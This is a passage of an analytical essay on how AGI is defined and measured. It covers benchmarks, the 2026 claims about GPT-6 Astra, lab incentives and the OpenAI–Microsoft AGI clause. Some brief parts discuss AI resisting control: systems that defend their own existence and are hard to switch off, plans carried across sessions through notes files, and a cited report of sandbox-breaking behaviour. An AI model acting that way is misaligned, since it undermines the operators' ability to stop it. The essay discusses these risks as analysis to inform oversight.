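| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

The system's lack of memory barely lowers the plain average. The geometric mean is too sensitive near zero, since raising the memory score from 0 to 1 percent, which would be of little practical use, lifts the total from 0 to 63.

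Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, because a complex system is limited by its weakest part. Fourati avoids choosing one kind of mean by using a formula that covers all of them:

score(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1 the formula gives the plain average, as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean. Fourati's measure is the average of score(p) over every p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24 percent, well below their plain averages of 27 and 58. (The 58 is one point above the total that *A Definition of AGI* now gives for GPT-5.)

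Fourati points out that these lower figures are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on one of them, depending on the version. This similarity is weak support for the figures, because scoring 20 percent on a puzzle test is not the same as being 20 percent of the way to AGI. The measure also depends on Fourati's choice to count a score of zero as one millionth, which keeps the formula from breaking down at zero. As a result, GPT-5's geometric mean appears as 16 percent when its true value is 0.

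Another option is to weight each domain by how central it is to intelligence, as Reynolds (2025) suggests in *From Checklists to Clusters*, based partly on how strongly the domain correlates with *g* in people. Reynolds objects that equal weights treat a missing memory as no worse than slowness, even though a slow system can still learn while one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. An illustrative set of weights gives reasoning 14 percent, working memory 12, speed 6 and long-term memory storage only 7. Despite Reynolds's objection, these weights penalize a missing memory less than equal weights do, so the score of the system with no memory would rise from 90 to 93 percent. GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to about 64 percent.

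Reynolds offers a better remedy in a second proposal, which tests whether abilities last. The Durable Learning Index measures how much of what a system has been taught it retains, without outside support, after later sessions and delays. Another measure compares the system's scores across domains before and after a disturbance, such as a delay or the loss of a tool, to check whether the pattern of strong and weak domains stays the same. This measure uses a correlation, so on its own it would miss a uniform decline. A system whose scores all fell by half would still get a perfect result.

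How abilities are divided into domains affects the score as much as the formula does. Reynolds notes that CHC theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, but the AGI score splits it in two. If they were one domain, GPT-5 would get 2 points out of 10, the average of its 0 and 4. The plain average over the nine remaining domains would be 61 percent rather than 57, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54, because a zero in any domain makes the geometric mean zero.

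Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one choice among many, and that a system with 90 percent overall and no long-term memory would be impaired by "amnesia". They recommend reporting the whole profile with the total. That seems the right answer to the aggregation problem, since combining ten unlike abilities into one number requires a judgment about how much each weakness matters, which depends on what the system is for.

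### Which people?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning. People vary with their upbringing, culture, schooling and access to tools, and the word "human" specifies no standard list of tasks or limit on time and resources. Majumdar concludes that the phrase expresses a sociological comparison and cannot define AGI.

Both schemes choose a reference point rather than finding a natural one. Burnell and colleagues specify a population, a set of tasks and the testing conditions, so another team could repeat the comparison even if it would have chosen differently. The AGI score's "well-educated adult" is less definite. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered every area tested, not anyone with a college degree. Many graduates would lose points on calculus, so this adult is closer to an ideal all-rounder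 than to a typical educated person.

Scoring above the median in every faculty is a demanding standard. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that does so in all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the human sample. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Abilities tend to go together, so the real share would be larger, but still well under half. Such a system would therefore be below the median in fewer faculties than most people in the sample.

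Majumdar's other objection is that people are not general in any formal sense. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar argument against the name "AGI", but Majumdar adds a mathematical treatment that defines generality only relative to a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of success and a limit on resources.

An AI system's overall success rate depends on how often each kind of task occurs. Suppose a system succeeds at 95 percent of tasks that need no memory of earlier days and 20 percent of those that do. If nine tasks in ten need no such memory, it succeeds at 87.5 percent overall. If only half do, the same system succeeds at 57.5 percent. Majumdar proves that even a tiny change in the mix of tasks can turn a pass into a fail if it adds tasks at which the system's performance collapses.

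This is a good reason to distrust any claim of AGI that doesn't specify the tasks. It is a weaker objection to human comparisons that do specify them, and Majumdar's own framework allows such comparisons.

### Tests made for people

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, not all the parts a mind needs. Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences in test scores, so if all adults had equally good memories, it would find no memory factor, even though everyone would still depend on memory. A machine might lack something that all people share and that no intelligence test was designed to detect.

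The tests may also measure something different when a machine takes them. Aguilera Briones observes that standardized procedures make a result repeatable but don't by themselves establish construct validity (that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure) or measurement invariance (that the same score means the same thing for different groups). For example, a person repeating a list of nonsense words has to remember them, while a language model may have the whole list in its input, so an identical score could reflect a different ability.

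Krakauer analyzed results for 39 AI models on 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) between 2019 and 2025. As with people, models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on others. Among the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, one factor explained 90 percent of the variation, far more than *g* explains in people.

The strong correlation could mean that AI models have a very strong general intelligence, but Krakauer gives more ordinary explanations. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so later models tend to do better in every domain. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers tune them to do well on known benchmarks. A sample of people has no such history. When Krakauer split the models by period and used four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92 percent in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent after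 September 2024, when models built for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The later figure comes from only four models, so the decline is suggestive at best. Krakauer's explanations for the correlation are more persuasive, and they are a reason not to assume that a high score in one domain predicts a model's ability in another, as it tends to for people.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that their scheme doesn't make that assumption. They test many narrow abilities directly so that a model can't use a strength in one area to hide a gap in another. Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines and that machines will probably have abilities people lack, and they call their list a starting point. The list also draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought, so it relies less on differences between healthy people.

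Reading ability is hard to compare because people take in text through their eyes or fingertips, whereas a language model receives it as data and doesn't have to make out the shapes of letters. Burnell and colleagues therefore compare results, requiring an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. This is sensible where the result is what matters, but it leaves open whether the system would do as well on a slightly different task.

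### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the surrounding software that supplies its instructions, tools and records. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward, because it is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because testing the model alone would not show how the product performs in use.

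Tools can defeat the purpose of a test, however. If a system looks up a historical date on the internet, a memory test measures its ability to search instead. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to decide for each test whether to allow tools, and at a minimum to give human participants the same tools as the system.

Suppose the owners of Ledger, the office system that retains nothing from week to week, give it a file of notes that it can search and update. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably consider the file another contortion, and Ledger's score for memory storage could stay at zero. Under the DeepMind approach, the file is part of the system, and Ledger might match people who have a notebook. Reynolds would retest Ledger without the notes to find out whether they extend an ability it has or make up for one it lacks.

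For questions about control, it is better to test the whole system than the model alone, because the whole system is what operators have to stop. A model with no lasting memory cannot carry a plan from one session to the next by itself, but it may be able to with a file of notes. The zero in the table could therefore understate what the system can do.

Even a complete ability profile omits some of what an operator needs to know. *A Definition of AGI* describes several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One is "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its existence. Another can plan and carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Either ability could make a system hard to switch off, and neither corresponds to a particular AGI score.

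Burnell and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do (its propensities), such as how readily it takes risks. Their ten faculties cover only what a system can do, so two systems with identical profiles could behave quite differently when an operator tells them to stop.

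## Has AGI been reached?

By December 2026 the best AI systems met some definitions of AGI and fell short of others. The argument over whether AGI existed had intensified on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can use ordinary software much as a person does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

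### The September claims

Brockman hedged on whether Astra was AGI, saying that people might one day look back on it as the first AGI but leaving users to decide whether it qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports his view that AGI had come in bits and pieces, and that the "AGI era" could be said to start with computer use. Earlier in the year he had put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He expected AGI to stay jagged but to manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, a standard that could at least be tested. Asked on 3 September whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, according to a Chinese commentary in Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？*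 ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026).

Huang made the claim without qualification, but he didn't define AGI. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips that trained Astra. This financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but in March he had declared AGI achieved by a much lower standard. Fortune reported that the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him whether AI could build a technology business worth $1 billion. Huang thought an agent could create an app that was briefly worth that much, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

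Gary Marcus replied that the September post offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester also criticises Marcus, who helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, for then moving the debate to ten tasks from a bet of his. It says several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

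### Astra against the tests people have proposed

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test is generally accepted. The candidates include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation; Nilsson's employment test; Wozniak's coffee test; and the ten tasks in Marcus's bet, which he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage agreed to treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

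Astra scored well on several newer tests. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 57.2 percent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. However, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other abilities on the list.

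The AGI Society also warns against giving one system credit for another's work. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, which Astra then formalized and verified. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it. Most definitions of AGI describe a single system, so a list of the best results from several models doesn't show that any one of them is AGI. A company could connect those models and call the combination one system, but then somebody would have to test it.

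### Learning an unfamiliar game

The result most relevant to Chollet's definition comes from ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of his puzzle test. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished, and a system's score depends on how its own number of actions compares.

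People can solve every game, but not everyone solves all of them efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives two sets of scores for Astra, one for each harness it used. The figures below are for games that ARC Prize does not publish openly.

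| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Software that kept the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Models like Astra produce private reasoning before each move, but the standard software discards it after the move and carries forward only the notes the model saves. OpenAI studied the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest moves as well. OpenAI's alternative kept the reasoning and summarized the record when it grew too long, which raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. ARC Prize made the same two changes for Astra's second set of scores.

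The higher scores seem to be a fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought between moves. The standard software is better for comparing models from different companies, since it tests them all the same way, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. Progress has been fast by both measures. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

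With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. In terms of Chollet's formula, it needed very little experience. But the formula also divides by prior knowledge, and Astra's training gave it a vast amount that the test doesn't measure. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not claim that Astra meets this definition. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people learn. Legg and Hutter's formula still doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI, although a set of unfamiliar games resembles the sample of environments they suggested for estimating it.

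### Doing paid work

Applying the OpenAI Charter's definition requires evidence about work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each includes a written brief, input files and a professional's finished work. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

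In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. That is a large rise in thirteen months, but 41.3 percent is not "most", and the model that prompted the September claims completed only about a fifth of the projects.

The index could overstate or understate AI's ability to do paid work as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical jobs and projects that require dealing with other people, which probably makes AI look more capable than it is. They also included a lot of design, audio and video, and proportionally less of the software and writing that models do best, which could make AI look less capable. The projects span 23 categories of freelancing, so few people, if any, could do two-fifths of them to a professional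 standard. A system could therefore be far more versatile than any single worker and still fail the Charter's test, because the Charter compares it with the whole workforce.

The Charter also requires a high degree of autonomy. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at an 80 percent success rate. The same commentary describes an AI that ran a small San Francisco shop by itself, fell behind on the rent, approved time off too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop is weak evidence, but the drop from 12 hours to 70 minutes is a good reason to doubt that these systems are "highly autonomous" yet.

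### Getting easy things right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the reliability of AI models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had three close variants. The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and related versions. The newest version of Astra, GPT-6.2, did best with 92.4 percent, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

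Small error rates add up. A model that answers 97 percent of questions correctly, with errors that fall at random, will get four in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. But the exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got wrong.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Other tests from November 2026 found similar weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that counting accuracy ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 percent across models, even though Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 perceptual abilities. *TuringSpace* (2026) analyzed how leading models failed at interactive spatial puzzles. In one case, a model counted the same person twice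 because they appeared on two cameras.

People also make mistakes of this kind. Some questions in *FlowBench* (2026) asked which object was closer after something in the scene had moved. When the movement changed the answer, people got only 54 percent right, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. Astra was more accurate than a pooled group of people in every category of questions about real scenes, although people beat all the untrained base models on simulated scenes. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that "human-level" perception is imperfect.

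People can typically count the objects in a picture, so taken strictly, Legg's definition excludes the current systems, as does Hassabis's more demanding one. Neither definition includes a reliability threshold, and someone who tolerates a few odd failures could conclude that the current systems meet Legg's.

Morris and colleagues' levels are more lenient, because they rate a general system by its performance on *most* cognitive tasks. The results since 2023 are strong evidence that Astra and Fable 5.2 have reached Competent, the level at which Morris and colleagues place Legg's definition, and the two systems may be higher. Nobody has confirmed this by testing both systems and a sample of skilled adults on a full set of tasks. Morris and colleagues also consider the ability to learn new skills essential, but the ARC-AGI-3 result covers only skills that a system can pick up within a single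 game.

### Proofs of famous problems

In some fields the best systems far outperform an ordinary adult. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. Fable 5.2 settled two open questions in theoretical physics, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). One of them concerned how black holes form in very small model universes. A calculation from 2003 had been too laborious to finish, and Fable completed it largely on its own.

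This is the best evidence that AI has reached Amodei's standard of being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In mathematics, that comparison is no longer far-fetched. But "most relevant fields" include much more than mathematics and theoretical physics, and AI has an advantage in writing proofs because a computer can check them, which it can't do for most other work, such as the decisions involved in running a shop.

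### The case that generality came years ago

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas reasons that although developers train a language model only to predict the next word, doing this well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity and can be asked to do an open-ended range of things.

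Human brains separate language from reasoning. People who lose their language through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak.

He is right that the step from narrow to general systems came with language models, and by that standard AGI is several years old. Morris and colleagues reached much the same view when they called ChatGPT Emerging AGI. But his argument omits the minimum level of skill that most other definitions include, so a chatbot that attempts everything and does much of it badly would still count as AGI.

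Huxiu treats the continuing dispute over whether AGI has been reached as evidence that it hasn't, reasoning that the dispute would end if it had. But the dispute could continue even then, because Agüera y Arcas and a defender of the Charter set different thresholds for AGI.

### The case that something is missing

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject a *Nature* essay's claim that AGI already existed. They argue that the term originally meant flexible, robust competence in new situations, and that inferring intelligence from high benchmark scores mistakes a sophisticated statistical approximation for intelligence itself. The first point is stronger. Failures on Humanity's First Exam support their concern about robustness, although Astra's performance in games it had never seen counts against the idea that models succeed only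 on familiar tests. The second point depends on how a system produces its answers, but Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which the paper cites in support, depends only on what an agent achieves. By that measure, a statistical approximation that achieved enough would count as intelligent.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how current systems learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. His objection resembles Chollet's objection to ignoring prior knowledge. It applies under a definition based on learning efficiency, but not under the Charter's definition, which doesn't include how much a system had to read.

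Goertzel finds that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades surely takes some creativity, whichever model did it. Astra also invented a compact notation for keeping track of the ARC-AGI-3 games. But in both cases someone else had supplied the problem. It is harder to test whether AI can come up with worthwhile questions of its own. ARC Prize wants future benchmarks to measure open-ended innovation, among other things.

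The two sides disagree most clearly about memory. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman answered that it is a detail whether memories are stored in the model's weights or in a scratchpad, a file where the system writes things down. He cares whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, and he said that scratchpads had taken models much further than people expected two years ago.

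Huxiu notes, however, that Astra discards the notation it invents for one task before starting the next. An experiment could partly settle the disagreement. If an agent with a file of notes spent a month in a new job and improved as much as a new employee does, it would be hard to argue that the agent couldn't learn. The ARC-AGI-3 games are too short to show this kind of improvement, and the Remote Labor Index scores each project separately.

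## Why do developers make AGI their goal?

The leading developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build AGI, though they define it differently and some prefer another name for it. They justify the goal by what AGI could do for people. They also expect to make a great deal of money from AGI, and each has rivals that would probably carry on if it stopped. A developer can be sincere about the benefits even if competition would keep it working on AGI without that motive.

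### What the developers say

OpenAI gave its reasons in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. OpenAI (2019) noted that building an AI system still took a lot of manual engineering for each well-defined task. It said an AGI would master more fields than any one person, at the level of a world expert in each, and see connections between disciplines that no human could. OpenAI wanted AGI to work with people on climate change, health care and personalized education. At Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues expect AGI to speed up scientific discovery and raise productivity, and mention universal assistants and new scientific tools.

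Anthropic makes a similar case without the word AGI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He adds that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

Meta and Microsoft talk more about superintelligence than about AGI. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help with their own aims, and contrasted it with rivals' plans to automate all valuable work. That November Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which is supposed to stay under human control. Talking about superintelligence also gives a company that thinks it has reached AGI a further goal.

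The argument from versatility has held up well. The same general models now write software, operate a computer and prove theorems, and nobody had to build a separate system for each. The argument from science is harder to judge because narrow systems have a good record too. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human and does nothing else. General models have produced many of the recent proofs in mathematics, but progress in medicine may be slower because drugs must be tested in patients.

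Anthropic also argues that it matters who builds the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, which pressures others to copy them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the method works better for a leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

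There is some evidence for the effect. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, reports that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. But some of Anthropic's own staff doubted that this was a race to the top. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned that week, warned that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. The argument itself also has a problem, because every developer can regard itself as the careful one, and if several do, they all have a reason to hurry.

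### Labour, capital and staff

The biggest potential market for AGI is paid work, and the OpenAI Charter defines AGI in terms of such work. Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year. An assistant that makes the employee 20 percent more productive is worth about $12,000 a year to the employer, while a system that does the whole job is worth up to $60,000. Developers therefore have a reason to aim for systems that work without a person, even if assistants are easier to build and supervise.

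According to the investor service Longport, Amodei has called AI a universal substitute for labour and said it could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also thought the top AI companies might reach $3 trillion in annual revenue. He meant the jobs figure as a warning, but an investor can read it as an estimate of the market's size.

Developers need investors because training takes so much computing power. In 2019 OpenAI said that selling a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus, so it would license some of its technology instead. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licensing was meant to pay for the work on AGI. By October 2025 Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion. Pessimists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) think the market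 value of AI companies has risen much further than their businesses warrant, though company leaders point to strong demand and soaring revenue. If the pessimists are right, part of that market value reflects hopes for what AI will become, and a company that gave up on AGI would have to explain the decision to its shareholders.

Few people can do the research, and an ambitious goal helps to attract them. Recruiting them can speed up a company's work, but they can also restrain it. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that a small group of top researchers has repeatedly clashed with company strategy, and that any deal between the companies or with the government will have to satisfy them. *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) reports that in November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely,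 and that some wanted training to stop.

Governments also compete over AI. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, told Congress in December that "America must win the global AI competition". Politicians without his commercial interest hold the same view. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, describes President Trump's position as "all gas, no brakes".

### The race between two firms

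In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter saying that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A small example with made-up numbers shows why.

Firms A and B share a market worth 12. Each can race, or restrain itself by spending extra months on safety before its next model. If both make the same choice, they get 6 each. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. But each firm that races makes a serious accident more likely. An accident would damage both firms, so each firm that races lowers the expected payoff of both by 3.

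| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back too and 7 by racing. If B races, A gets −1 by holding back and 0 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 0, when they could have had 6 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

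Each firm is better off racing because it gains 4 in extra sales and takes on only 3 in risk. Its racing also imposes a risk of 3 on the rival and perhaps far more on the public, which the table leaves out. A firm would be better off holding back if it came to see the danger to itself as greater than the gain. With a risk of 5 instead of 3, neither firm would race, even if the other did. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. Holding back would also be better for a firm if customers and recruits punished haste enough to bring the gain from racing below 3, which is the aim of the Race to the Top.

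Courts could also change the numbers. If a firm that raced had to compensate its rival, racing would cost it 6 and bring in only 4. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of his science and technology council, wants product liability rather than a system of official approval to discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability works for accidents that a company can pay for, but it deters much less when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, because bankruptcy limits what the company can lose.

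The other way out is an agreement. Suppose the firms play repeatedly, and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A firm that breaks the agreement gets 7 once and 0 in every later round, while one that keeps it gets 6 each time. Keeping it is at least as good if the chance of another round is at least one in seven. But each firm has to be able to see what the other is doing, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. And a firm that expects AI to start improving itself may think that whoever wins this round wins permanently, in which case the threat of later punishment won't deter it.

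A deal between two firms also doesn't bind a third. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his November essay, estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day delay would use up half of a six-month lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he therefore combines his proposals for slowing down with restrictions on chip exports to China and better protection against model theft.

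Developers sometimes hold back on their own despite strong pressure not to. OpenAI paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and Anthropic postponed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. So far, developers acting alone have held back for weeks, and the letter's signatories were asking for restraint that could last longer.

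### The Microsoft clause

For almost seven years, some of the money in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The 2019 deal made Microsoft the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

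The Charter's definition was too vague for a contract of this kind. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work, and OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

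Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor substitute. A system that matched people at everything could miss the profit target because competitors offered the same thing for less. The reported wording also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so somebody would have had to forecast them, and OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one.

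In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The new terms also made such a declaration matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Once the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also lose access to confidential research methods, if that had not already ended in 2030. The terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* noted that the companies had published no clear definition, no criteria and no names for the panel.

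The panel never had to rule. Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026 that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Willison took the new wording to mean that the AGI clause was dead. Brockman's claim about AGI that September could no longer set off a dispute over billions of dollars.

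### Should AGI be the goal at all?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors, argues that making AGI the goal does harm. It describes six traps. The shared term hides disagreement about what researchers are trying to build. Vague aims lead to claims that no experiment could refute. Presenting the goal as purely technical hides choices about values. Incentives or luck can lead researchers to adopt a goal with little merit. Pursuing generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for. A few rich companies set the direction, while the people affected and experts from other fields have little say.

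Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the Charter's emphasis on economic value as an example of a goal chosen by incentives, and they also criticize the reported $100 billion threshold. They want researchers to adopt many specific goals and let more people help choose them. They admit they cannot rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve the problem. But they argue that much of AGI's appeal lies in having one unifying goal, which they object to, and that the word encourages hype however carefully researchers define it.

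They are right about vagueness, as the Microsoft clause shows. Their doubts about generality as a technical aim look weaker after the results of 2026, but they cite a related argument that still holds. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that engineers test a product under its standard operating conditions, and that a system meant for any environment has none. This is a good argument for narrow tools. A hospital can test an X-ray-reading program on X-rays, and can go back to its radiologists if it has to switch the program off. But somebody has to build, test and maintain a separate tool for every job, which was OpenAI's complaint in 2019.

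In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would remove the incentive to race, at least within the United States. But enforcing it would require a legal test for when AI surpasses human capabilities, and the competing definitions don't supply one.

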